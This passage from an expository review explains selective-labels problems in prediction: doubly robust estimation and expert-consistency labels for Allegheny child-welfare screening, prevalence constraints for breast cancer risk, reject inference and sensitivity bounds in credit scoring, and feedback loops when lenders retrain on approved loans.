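It predicts the outcome of every call, then corrects the total using the prediction errors on closed calls. Suppose the outcome model correctly predicts 10% for short-record families but predicts only 30% for long-record ones. Its predictions add up to 50 + 150 = 200 new reports. But among the 100 closed long-record calls, there were 40 new reports, ten more than predicted. Each of those ten has a weight of five, so the correction adds 50, for a total of 250.

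The estimate is also right if the outcome model is correct and the weights are wrong, because the model then makes no systematic errors for the weights to multiply. The estimate fails if both are wrong.

| Analyst's mistake | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Predicts 30% instead of 40% for long records | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Thinks the county closes 50% of long-record calls instead of 20% | 25% | 13% | 25% |
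| Both | 20% | 13% | 22% |

Both methods still need ignorability and overlap. Suppose screeners chose which long-record families to investigate partly because of what callers told them, and 60% of the 400 they chose would have had another report if the county had closed the call. The true rate for all 1,000 calls is then 33%, but every method gives 25%, even if the analyst handles the recorded data correctly.

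Coston and colleagues consider ignorability reasonable for the Allegheny data because the records include the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. But De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe what callers say as a crucial source of information that an algorithm does not have. The screeners' ratings may capture much of it, but nobody can tell from the records how much is missing.

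Coston and colleagues also used the doubly robust method to test models, replacing each call's outcome with the quantity in square brackets. The model of past practice looked better when tested on recorded outcomes, there was little difference between the models on closed calls alone, and the counterfactual model looked better on the doubly robust test. In simulated data, where the researchers knew the true answer, the doubly robust test came closest to it, while the wrong model looked better on recorded outcomes. But the simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions, so it cannot show that the Allegheny records meet them.

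The tests also gave different results on fairness. The counterfactual model's risk estimates seemed less accurate for one racial group than another when judged by recorded outcomes. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the county investigating calls about black families more often, which lowered those families' recorded risk. In the doubly robust test, the model's predicted risks were close to the estimated rates for both black and white families.

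A follow-up, *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020), adapted the doubly robust method for tools that will lack some of the facts in past records. In one set of simulations, the adapted method predicted risks more accurately than the alternatives, but every method made its largest errors on the riskiest cases.

### What happens as overlap disappears

The correction becomes unstable when the county closes very few calls of one kind. In the next table, only the chance that the county closes a call about a long-record family changes.

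| Chance of closing | Closed calls out of 500 | Weight on each | Effect of one more new report on the overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 5 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 2% | 10 | 50 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.2% | 1 | 500 | 50 percentage points |
| 0% | 0 | Undefined | No outcomes to use |

The weight, 1/e(X), grows without limit as the chance of closing a call approaches zero. The doubly robust estimate applies the same weight to the outcome model's errors. A good outcome model makes those errors smaller on average, but a single case it predicts badly can still dominate the estimate. If the county closes no calls of a certain kind, the model's errors on those calls can't be measured, and the estimate for those families depends entirely on extrapolating from others.

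Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since the screener already knows what to do. This makes sense for a tool that advises only on doubtful calls, but a tool that scores every call will still score the cases the analyst left out.

### Treating experts' agreement as a label

Overlap fails exactly where all the experts agree, as De-Arteaga and colleagues pointed out in 2018. They proposed using the agreement itself as evidence.

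Their model predicted removal from home, which has a label only after an investigation, so D = 1 now means that the county investigated. They first trained a separate model to predict the screener's decision. The county recorded that decision for every call, so this model has no selective labels problem. They then added the calls with less than a 5% predicted chance of investigation to the training data with the label "no removal". Finally, they weighted the investigated calls by the inverse of their predicted chance of investigation. Outside the group with added labels, that chance is at least 5%, so no weight is above 20. The weighting still relies on ignorability.

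In records of calls about 47,305 Allegheny children, the added labels did not change overall accuracy. There were few calls that screeners predictably closed, and the model trained on investigated calls already gave those few a fairly low risk. The researchers then altered the data so that any call with a predicted chance of investigation of 90% or less counted as closed and safe. A model trained only on the remaining outcomes performed poorly on the newly closed calls, and adding the experts' labels corrected this. But the alteration guaranteed that the experts were right, so the result is not evidence that real screeners are right when they agree.

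The 2021 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues dealt with a further difficulty. Each call has only one screener, and people who work different shifts receive different kinds of call. A decision may therefore be predictable because of one person's habits. For each call, the researchers calculated how much the predicted decision would change if one screener's past decisions counted for slightly more in training. They treated experts as consistent only where the decision was at least 95% predictable and did not depend on just a few people. The training label was then

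label = D where experts are consistent, and Y everywhere else

Unlike the earlier method, this one also uses consistent decisions to investigate, and it replaces any recorded outcome with the decision. The researchers do this because they consider removal a narrow measure of risk. A child may be in danger and a family may need help even if the county never removes the child.

They tested the method on 46,544 calls, looking at the quarter of investigated calls with the highest scores. The model with expert labels identified more calls in which the investigator confirmed the allegation or the county offered services than a model trained on removals alone, and was about as good at identifying removals. Its training labels included neither confirmed allegations nor services, so the screeners' agreement evidently contained information about risk that removals miss. The test could not show whether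 the calls that screeners consistently closed were safe, because those calls had no outcomes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest a deferral policy in which experts decide the cases they judge consistently and the model specialises in the rest. This would avoid training the model on a mistake the experts share, but the experts would continue to make it.

### Copying a shared mistake

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much damage a shared mistake could do by simulating 20 experts who decided which patients in emergency-department records needed priority. They varied how the experts treated women and measured the AUC for identifying patients who really needed priority.

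| Simulated experts | AUC when trained on outcomes alone | AUC with expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them turn down every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them wrongly turn down 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One of them sees 95% of the women and turns them all down | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All of them turn down every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

With this method, the model mostly did not learn prejudices that only some experts held or that affected only some of their decisions, but it did learn a mistake when every expert made it every time.

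The researchers suggest watching for a large change in how often the model selects people from each group. In the simulation, the gap in selection rates between women and men changed by 59 percentage points when all the experts turned down every woman, and by 10 to 21 points in the other three cases. In the Allegheny data, adding expert labels changed the share of top-scoring calls that involved a black child only from 49% to 50%. That is somewhat reassuring about race, but the check would not detect other mistaken beliefs, such as one about a particular type of allegation.

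Agreement among Allegheny's screeners is weaker evidence than agreement among people who see the results of their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found evidence of racial bias. They estimate that, before introducing its tool, the county was 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a black child than one about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. A difference of that size would not necessarily make decisions 95% predictable, so the consistency method might not copy it.

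Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigation rates fell by 3.3 points after screeners began to see the tool's scores. False positives and false negatives also became less common for both black and white children. These results are for a score that was based on removals and used as advice. They also counted errors by whether a removal followed, so harm that never led to a removal would not appear in their error rates.

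### Disease tests and known prevalence

An outside figure can sometimes reveal an error that can't be detected from the records alone. Suppose the county with 1,000 calls knew that 33% would have led to another report if it had closed them all. Of those 330 calls, 80 were among the 500 it closed, so the other 250 must be among the 500 it investigated, a rate of 50%. The weighted estimate of 25% for all calls implied a rate of only 34% among the investigated ones. A county has no obvious source for such a figure, but public health researchers have estimated how common many diseases are in the whole population.

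Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, used this kind of knowledge to estimate risk among patients whom doctors had not tested. A doctor may notice that a patient is in pain or looks ill, even if nobody records it, so the method does not assume ignorability. It includes the unrecorded information in a model of both disease and testing. Let D = 1 if the patient has a test, Y = 1 if the patient has the disease, and Z be the unrecorded information. Then

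r = X·β + Z

P(Y = 1) = s(r)

P(D = 1) = s(α × r + X·δ)

The function s converts any number into a probability. The risk score r depends on Z and on the recorded features, which have weights β. The number α measures how strongly testing depends on risk, and the weights δ represent everything else that affects testing, such as an age limit for screening or poor access to a doctor.

The model becomes Heckman's selection model if the test result is a number instead of a yes or no, Z follows a normal distribution, and the testing equation uses the normal curve in place of s. The data then determine the answer only because of the assumed shapes of the equations and distributions, so the estimates are often imprecise. The problem is even harder when outcomes are yes or no.

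Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two constraints. The prevalence constraint requires the average risk in the model to match the known rate of the disease. The expertise constraint sets at least one weight in δ to zero, so the feature with that weight affects testing only through its effect on risk. For example, they suggest a patient's height should not affect whether a doctor tests for cancer, once the model has accounted for risk.

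They prove for the Heckman case that fixing one of the model's unknowns cannot, on average, make the estimates of the others less precise. Those estimates can still be wrong if the constraint is wrong. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint brought almost all the estimates closer to the truth, but the simulated data followed the model's equations and the constraints were correct.

### Breast cancer among women who had no mammogram

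The researchers then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large British health research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those tested received a diagnosis of breast cancer. From national statistics, Balachandar and colleagues set the rate for all the women at 2%. The average rate among the untested then follows from

0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × (rate among the untested) = 2%

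which gives about 1%. Without the constraint, the data alone would allow any rate from 0% to 100%.

The model relies on its equations and the expertise constraint to identify which untested women are at high risk, because the average does not show this. The researchers allowed age, genetic risk, race and socioeconomic features to affect testing for reasons other than cancer risk, and assumed that the remaining features could affect it only through cancer risk.

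The researchers could check the predictions for untested women who attended a later visit. Among these women, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had breast cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth. For tested women, the figures were 6.0% and 1.8%. The AUC was 0.63 in both groups, which is modest but similar to established models using comparable information. Women who came back may differ from those who didn't, but few studies of selective labels have any later outcomes for cases that initially lacked them.

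The researchers also withheld each woman's family history of breast cancer from the model. Among the fifth of women with the highest estimated Z, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% of the fifth with the lowest. The estimates of Z therefore captured some of the withheld information.

Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that cancer risk first rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. The model had applied their risk to untested women of the same age. The constraint ruled this out because it would have pushed the estimated cancer rate above the known rate, and the model learned a more plausible relationship with age.

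The results also suggested where doctors could allocate tests better. Women with high genetic risk had fewer mammograms than their overall risk would justify, perhaps because their doctors did not have the genetic information. The estimates also suggested that black and Asian women were tested too little, but these groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

A small error in the prevalence figure can greatly change the estimate for untested women. If the true rate for all the women were 2.5% instead of 2%, the rate among the untested would be about 2%, twice the original estimate. The prevalence figure can be wrong because national cancer statistics count diagnoses and can miss disease in untested people, and because volunteers for a research database may differ from the general population. Balachandar and colleagues' method can also take an approximate prevalence instead of an exact one,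 so the estimated risks reflect uncertainty about the figure.

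## Consumer loans: testing a credit score without refused applicants' repayments

Nobody publishes the share of refused loan applicants who would have repaid, whereas researchers studying breast cancer can look up how common it is among all women. A credit score ranks applicants by their risk of default. When a lender tests the score only on past borrowers, it can look better or worse than it is, depending on what the lender measures.

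Suppose a lender scored 1,000 applicants and accepted everyone outside the riskiest group.

| Score group | Applicants | Would default | Past decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 400 | 20 (5%) | Accepted |
| Medium risk | 300 | 60 (20%) | Accepted |
| High risk | 300 | 180 (60%) | Refused |

The lender wants to know how many defaults to expect if it uses the score to accept the safest 70% of applicants. It tests this rule on its 700 past borrowers by picking the safest 490, which includes all 400 low-risk people and 90 medium-risk ones. About 38 of the 490 defaulted, or 7.8%. But the safest 70% of all applicants include the 400 low-risk people and all 300 medium-risk ones, and 11.4% of these 700 would default. The test underestimates the default rate because the lender's old decisions had already removed the riskiest applicants.

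The same records make the score look worse at ranking people than it is. Its AUC is 0.68 on the 700 borrowers and would be 0.81 on all 1,000 applicants, because the borrowers include no one from the high-risk group, which is easy to tell apart from the others. AUC on past borrowers can also be too high, as in Chien and colleagues' simulations, where the model was wrong about a group it always refused.

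### Giving labels to people who never had a loan

Reject inference methods assign outcomes to refused applicants, but differ in what they assume about them. Suppose a model trained on accepted borrowers gives each of 100 refused applicants a 30% risk of default.

Cutoff labelling compares each prediction with a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the lender labels all 100 refused applicants as repaying, although its model predicts 30 defaults. The method assumes that the model's predictions for refused applicants are accurate and that rounding them to yes or no does little harm. A cruder method labels every refused applicant a defaulter.

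Parcelling groups refused applicants by score and labels a random share of each group as defaulters. The lender could label 30 of the 100 as defaulters, or 45 if it thinks refused people are 1.5 times as likely to default as accepted people with the same score. The adjustment allows for unrecorded information, but only if the analyst guesses its size correctly.

Heckman-type models apply Heckman's correction, originally used for employment and wages, to loan acceptance and default. They also allow for unrecorded information, but the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, the bivariate probit, still assumes a joint normal distribution.

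In self-learning, a model labels only the refused applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, adds them to the training data, retrains and repeats. The method assumes that confident predictions are usually correct even for people unlike any past borrower. If they are not, each new round trains the model on errors from the previous one.

Lenders can also reweight accepted borrowers to represent refused applicants. This requires ignorability, which is easier to defend for an automated lender than for a judge. If a scorecard makes every decision and the lender has kept all its inputs, no unrecorded information affected who got a loan. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that the assumption can fail if staff overrule the scorecard, for example because of a court judgment over a debt, or if new privacy rules stop the lender from using facts that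 it based earlier decisions on.

However, a scorecard with a strict cut-off also removes overlap, because nobody beyond the cut-off has a loan.

Past results for reject inference have been discouraging. *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019) compared parcelling and a form of reweighting with a model trained on accepted borrowers alone, and found no significant differences. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier paper by some of Kozodoi's group, found little evidence in previous studies that the standard techniques improve a scorecard. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit questionable and advises care. But most studies tested their methods on accepted borrowers, so they could have missed a real improvement or reported a false one.

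### A lender that approved 1,967 applicants at random

Kozodoi and colleagues had test data that most earlier studies lacked. Monedo, an online lender, had approved some applicants for small loans in Spain at random, including people it would normally have refused. The researchers knew 2,409 facts about each application and counted a loan as a default if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

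| Applications | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the usual way | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The default rate was 1.7 times as high among the randomly approved applicants as among those accepted in the usual way. The proportions of accepted and refused applications in the file cannot reflect the lender's normal decisions, because even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%, lower than in the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. At that rate, between 73% and 84% of the applicants Monedo refused would have defaulted, if the random sample represents the same applicants.

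The researchers trained a model after each kind of correction and tested it on the random sample. They measured its AUC and the default rate among the applicants it would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
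| Transform the inputs with a neural network to reduce the bias | 0.730 | 30.6% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Label them using a credit bureau's score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Cutoff labelling | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made little difference, and a few made results much worse. The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, performed best and would reduce a lender's defaults from 239 to 221 per 1,000 loans.

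The method is more selective about which refused applicants it labels. It first discards those least like accepted borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like accepted borrowers, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the most certainty, adding more defaulters than repayers because refused applicants are riskier on average. The lender trains the scorecard itself with XGBoost, a more flexible method. Because a different model assigns the labels, the scorecard is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. The process repeats until the scorecard stops improving. Most of the gain came from discarding applicants before labelling.

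Kozodoi and colleagues report that the method was significantly better than every alternative on both measures in the table. But all 100 trials resampled the same 1,967 people, so the significance tests provide little evidence of how much the advantage would vary with a different sample of applicants or at another lender.

In simulations where every outcome was known, missing labels raised the default rate among accepted applicants by about six percentage points on average, and bias-aware self-learning reversed about a quarter of that increase. Labelling every refused applicant produced weaker scorecards than labelling a carefully chosen few, because errors in the added labels outweighed the benefit of a more representative sample. The Heckman model did better than self-learning only when staff overruled more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automated,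 so they probably involved little unrecorded information for the Heckman model to correct for.

### Why better testing was worth more

The researchers also used the random sample to find out which testing method came closest to a scorecard's true performance. Their proposed method, Bayesian evaluation, gives refused applicants temporary labels for the test:

1. Take each refused applicant's default probability from an earlier scorecard.
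2. Draw a label at random with that probability, so that an applicant with a 70% risk counts as a defaulter in about 70% of draws.
3. Test the new scorecard on the accepted and refused applicants together.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average result settles.

The table shows the typical error of each method, compared with the result on randomly approved applicants.

| Test method | Error in AUC | Error in default rate among those accepted |
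|---|---|---|
| Accepted borrowers only | 0.123 | 3.6 percentage points |
| Reweighted accepted borrowers | 0.128 | 3.2 percentage points |
| Doubly robust estimate | Not available | 11.7 percentage points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 percentage points |

A lender without random approvals could therefore have tested a credit score much more accurately by using its old scores than by leaving out refused applicants. The doubly robust method from the child-welfare studies did badly here, where the researchers had to adapt it for lending and apply it to thousands of features.

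Bayesian evaluation relies on the old scorecard being roughly right about refused applicants. If the lender refused people because of unrecorded warning signs, their true risk is higher than the score suggests, and the test will be too optimistic. It can also favour a new model that repeats the old one's errors, because the temporary labels come from the old model. In the simulations, it was more accurate than testing on accepted borrowers alone, even when the researchers corrupted the old scores, but its errors were still large. The true default rate among accepted applicants was about 21%, compared with an estimate of 1.4% from accepted borrowers alone. Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 20 percentage points to nine.

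Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the profit a lender would gain from better testing when it chooses what share of applicants to accept. A lender that underestimates defaults accepts too many people. Assuming loans average $375 and the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, they calculated that using Bayesian evaluation to choose the share adds $29.27 of profit per loan. Training with bias-aware self-learning adds only $2.97.

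The paper describes the $29.27 gain as a profit improvement of about 8%, but it is about 8% of the amount lent. It would be a far larger share of profit, since by the paper's formula a lender with a 22% default rate earns only about $16 per loan. The paper also reports that the gain is at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan, which does not match the $29.27. Both figures are well above the gain from better training, but they come from simulated loan amounts and interest rates, not from a lender's accounts. The gain also shrinks if defaulters repay nearly everything or almost nothing, because every test then recommends about the same acceptance rate.

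### A German bank without random approvals

Few lenders approve a random sample of applicants. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined what can go wrong without such a sample, using records from a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 61%, if all of them would have.

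In an analysis published in 2013, Bücker and others tried to correct for the bank's use of unrecorded information. They used a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps predict repayment but has no influence of its own on acceptance. They chose the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address.

Suppose people who have lived at their address for longer are more likely to repay, but the bank ignores this when it decides whom to accept. If accepted applicants have still lived at their addresses for longer than similar refused applicants, the bank must have picked out good payers in some other way. The size of the difference indicates how well it did so, and therefore how much riskier the refused applicants were. If time at an address is unrelated to repayment, there will be no such difference, however much the bank knew about the applicants.

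Time at the address met one of the two requirements. It had no detectable effect on acceptance (p = 0.939), but it was almost useless for predicting repayment. Its strength as a predictor was 0.33, on a scale where analysts usually want at least 10 and an unrelated variable would typically reach 0.45 by chance.

Bücker reproduced the 2013 results and checked how precisely the data determined the correction. The published estimate implies that a good payer's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad payer with the same recorded characteristics. Values from 1.6 to about 630,000 fit the data reasonably well. The lowest would mean that the bank hardly used any unrecorded information, and the highest that it could identify future defaulters almost perfectly. This range is approximate, because Bücker has not shown that it would contain the true value 95% of the time.

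No other recorded characteristic would have worked. Of the 13 in total, four had no detectable effect on acceptance, but all four were weak predictors of repayment, with values of 3.0 or less. The only characteristic with a value above 10 was the credit bureau's score, which the bank clearly used in its decisions.

A second problem was that the bank accepted only 6.5% of new customers who applied, compared with 63.4% of existing ones, so a few accepted new customers had to represent many refused ones. One borrower received a weight of 307. A weighted average of all 4,000 borrowers was about as precise as an unweighted average of 342 borrowers. Leaving out new customers would make the weights more stable, but the bank knows least about them.

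### Why a good scorecard leaves nothing to work with

Bücker argues that the shadow variable was missing because of how scorecards are built. A scorecard built to predict default will use any characteristic that improves its predictions, and that characteristic then affects who gets a loan. The characteristics it leaves out usually don't help predict default. Bücker proves that if the lender chose the best scorecard of a given type and decides by its score, any characteristic that improves that scorecard's predictions also has an effect of its own on acceptance.

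The exceptions are characteristics that affect risk in a way the scorecard cannot represent. If the youngest and oldest applicants are both riskier than those in between, a scorecard that can only add or subtract points steadily with age will miss the pattern. An analyst could then use an applicant's distance from middle age as a shadow variable. In Bücker's simulations, a characteristic was useful as a shadow variable only when the scorecard missed its effect entirely.

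A much larger dataset gave the same result. Lending Club, an American online lender, published records of 1,839,397 applications from 2014, of which it funded 223,102. All six characteristics Bücker tested affected acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of repayment, but it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

A person refused by one bank may have borrowed elsewhere, so lenders can sometimes substitute repayments on that other debt for the missing ones. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia tested this industry practice on a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records (*Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*). They found that leaving out refused applicants significantly affected how accurately a model predicted defaults. The substitute may still mislead, because someone who keeps up with a small credit card bill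 might not manage a large loan.

### Limiting how different the hidden outcomes can be

A lender that cannot estimate the difference between accepted and refused applicants can do a sensitivity analysis, assuming how large the difference might be and calculating bounds from that assumption. These bounds lie between the single estimate obtained by assuming ignorability and Manski's worst-case bounds.

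One common form limits how much the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) can differ between accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded features. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which half of the cases with observed outcomes have the outcome of interest. For a lender, this would mean that half of the accepted applicants with certain recorded features default, so their odds are 1 to 1. If the odds for refused applicants with the same features differ by at most a factor of 2, they lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so their unobserved default rate is between one third and two thirds.

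In general, if accepted applicants default at a rate p and the odds may differ by a factor of Γ, the hidden rate lies between

p ÷ (p + Γ × (1 − p)) and Γ × p ÷ (1 − p + Γ × p)

If the lender accepted 40% of these applicants, the default rate for all of them is between 40% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 33%) and 60% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 67%). The worst-case bounds would be 20% and 80%. Setting Γ to 1 assumes ignorability and gives a single answer of 50%.

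An analyst cannot tell from the records whether 2 is the right factor, but can choose one from knowledge of how the lender made decisions, or calculate how large the factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A conclusion that fails at a factor of 1.1 depends heavily on ignorability, while only a very large hidden difference would overturn one that holds for factors up to 5.

Bücker applied a similar limit to the German bank's 5,908 existing customers. Nine scorecard coefficients were statistically significant when estimated from accepted borrowers. Three of them were no longer significant when estimated for all these applicants, even assuming no hidden differences. When a good payer could be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad payer with the same recorded characteristics, only one of the nine, the difference in risk for applicants in the lowest credit bureau class,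 had a clear direction at the 95% level.

### Bounds for an Australian bank's credit score

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies bounds to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Some of the unfunded applications came from people who turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because another lender had offered better terms, so a model of the bank's own decisions would not fully explain which outcomes are missing.

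They limited the ratio of default rates instead of the ratio of odds. With a factor of Γ, unfunded applicants are at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features, and at most Γ times as likely. If r is the default rate of the funded applicants and u is the share of applications that were not funded, the highest possible rate for all of them is

r × (1 + (Γ − 1) × u)

If 2% of funded loans default, two thirds of applications are unfunded and the factor is 2, the overall default rate is between 2% and 3.3%. When defaults are this rare, it makes little difference whether the factor limits rates or odds. At a default rate of 50%, a factor of 2 would allow a default rate of up to 100% among unfunded applications if it limits rates, compared with 67% if it limits odds.

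Rambachan and colleagues built a cautious credit score that predicts each applicant's highest possible risk, and compared it with a score trained only on funded loans. If the bank funded the lowest-scoring third of applications, switching to the cautious score with a factor of 2 would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications.

The formula explains some of these changes. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same default rate when funded, but the bank funded 90% of one group and 10% of the other. The cautious score raises the first group's estimated risk by 10% and the second group's by 90%. A bank that followed it would tend to keep refusing the people it had seldom funded. The score protects the bank if these applicants default more often than expected, but nothing in the data shows that it predicts their repayments more accurately.

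The researchers also used bounds to test the ordinary score. Its AUC was 0.637 under ignorability and between 0.575 and 0.705 with a factor of 1.5, so the bank's score could be anywhere from only slightly better than chance to moderately good.

The bounds were more informative about the difference in the score's error between income groups. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. Hidden outcomes could explain this difference only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Someone who knows the bank's lending practices can judge whether that is plausible.

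The difference is harder to interpret. At a default rate of 2%, a score that predicted no defaults would have a mean squared error of about 0.02. The much larger errors here suggest that the predicted probabilities were far too high or that the test sample contained extra defaults. If the probabilities were too high, the gap may partly reflect higher predicted probabilities for people on low incomes rather than less accurate ranking. The AUC did not clearly differ between the groups (0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it).

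### Which hidden outcomes are most worth recovering

Some missing outcomes are recorded elsewhere, such as in another hospital's files. Mansouri studied which ones to look up first, when each costs money to recover, in order to narrow the bounds on a model's average error in the 5% of cases it predicts worst. These "losses" are squared errors in predicted probabilities, not a lender's financial losses.

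Selective labels make large errors easy to miss. Mansouri compared three models on 390,644 Lending Club applications from 2012, of which 53,367 had become loans with known outcomes. In the worst 5% of cases, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest errors on the issued loans but the largest when Mansouri estimated the results for all applicants. This estimate required considerable extrapolation even under ignorability, because none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 had received a loan.

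To check the method against known answers, Mansouri took loans with recorded outcomes and hid about 55% of the labels. Repaid and defaulted loans had different chances of being hidden, which made the odds of default differ by a factor of up to 3. Mansouri did this 20 times and compared three pairs of models each time. With a factor of 3, the bounds correctly identified the better model in 37 of 60 comparisons and left 23 undecided. Under ignorability, the method always chose a model, but it chose the wrong one in 16 of 120 comparisons across two measures of large errors. The factor has to be large enough, since the estimated bounds never contained the true error with any factor below 2 that Mansouri tried.

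The value of recovering a label depends on how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would change the measured error. If a model gives an applicant a 50% chance of default, its squared error is 0.25 whether the applicant repays or defaults, so learning the outcome cannot change the measured error. If it gives another applicant a 10% chance, the error is 0.01 if the applicant repays and 0.81 if the applicant defaults. If only errors above 0.5 count as large, the second applicant's outcome determines whether the model made a large error. If 10% of similar applicants with known outcomes defaulted, and the odds of default may be up to 3 times higher or lower when the outcome is hidden, the hidden default rate could be between 3.6% and 25%.

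For each hidden outcome, Mansouri calculates

value = width of the range for the hidden rate × difference between the two possible large errors ÷ cost of recovery

Each error counts only by the amount it exceeds the cut-off, so the second applicant's outcome is worth 0.214 × 0.31, or about 0.07, if every recovery costs 1. The first applicant's outcome is worth nothing. Looking up the cases a model is least sure about, a common approach in machine learning, would often waste the budget here.

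In the experiment with hidden loan outcomes, recovering about 16% of the missing labels, starting with the most valuable, removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, meaning the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%. The bounds are for one fixed model and cut-off, so the result does not mean that the model's predictions became 61% more accurate.

When Mansouri also retrained the model on the recovered labels, its average error in the worst 5% of cases was 0.854, compared with 0.868 after random recovery. Its average error over all cases was slightly higher, at 0.136 compared with 0.135. Avoiding large errors does not by itself make a score useful. A model that gave every applicant a 50% chance of default would never have an error above 0.25, but a lender could not use it to decide whom to accept.

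Every loan hidden in this experiment had a real outcome to recover, but a refused applicant has no such outcome because the loan was never made. Another lender's records can sometimes offer a reasonable substitute. Otherwise, a lender has to make the loan and accept the possible loss to see whether someone it would refuse can repay, as Monedo did with its random approvals.

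## Retraining a lending model on the loans it approved

Lenders periodically retrain their credit-scoring models on the loans they approved, so a mistake about refused applicants can persist through many versions.

### One cycle, step by step

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that repeats four steps:

1. The current model scores a new batch of applicants.
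2. The bank approves those it expects to repay and refuses the rest.
3. The approved applicants repay or default, and the bank records the outcomes.
4. The bank adds these loans to its records and trains the next model on all of them.

If C(i) is the set of borrowers on record after cycle i, and M(i) is the model trained on them, then

C(i) = C(i − 1) plus the new applicants whom M(i − 1) approves

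The researchers used records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, 31,389 loans from the Chinese platform PPDai and 121,974 from Lending Club. Each simulation started with a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 people, so the first model had representative data. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on the outcomes of all applicants, including those the bank refused.

Over successive cycles, the bank's model usually became slightly less accurate. Its precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, stayed level or improved a little, and its recall, the share of good payers it approves, rose markedly. Scarone and Baeza-Yates warn that an outside observer would think the system was improving.

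Recall calculated from the bank's records can rise even if the model never changes. Suppose a model approves half of the good payers in every batch of 1,000 applicants. The bank starts with outcomes for everyone in one batch, then processes four more batches and records outcomes only for the loans it approves.

| | Good payers approved | Good payers refused | Bad payers approved | Bad payers refused | Accuracy | Recall |
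|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 200 | 200 | 100 | 500 | 70% | 50% |
| Bank's records after four more batches | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 68% | 83% |
| All 5,000 applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 70% | 50% |

The bank wrongly refuses another 800 good payers, but none of them appears in its records.

Judging by the published scores, the simulated bank may have approved the people it expected to default. One model for the Taiwanese data had an accuracy of 81%, a precision of 65% and a recall of 35%, which is possible only if about 23% of people belong to the class that the bank approves. In that dataset, about 22% of customers defaulted and 78% repaid. If the bank did approve the expected defaulters, recall would still be misleading, but the size of the changes might not apply to a real lender.

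A model retrained on the loans it approved can still improve as the lender collects more loans, as one did in simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues.

### Reject inference and a few test loans

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) studied the loop again with two machine-learning methods and three real datasets. When the lender used reject inference to fill in the missing outcomes, measured accuracy rose while recall fell sharply. Bücker, who cites this result, adds that lending data may not contain the information needed to make the correction.

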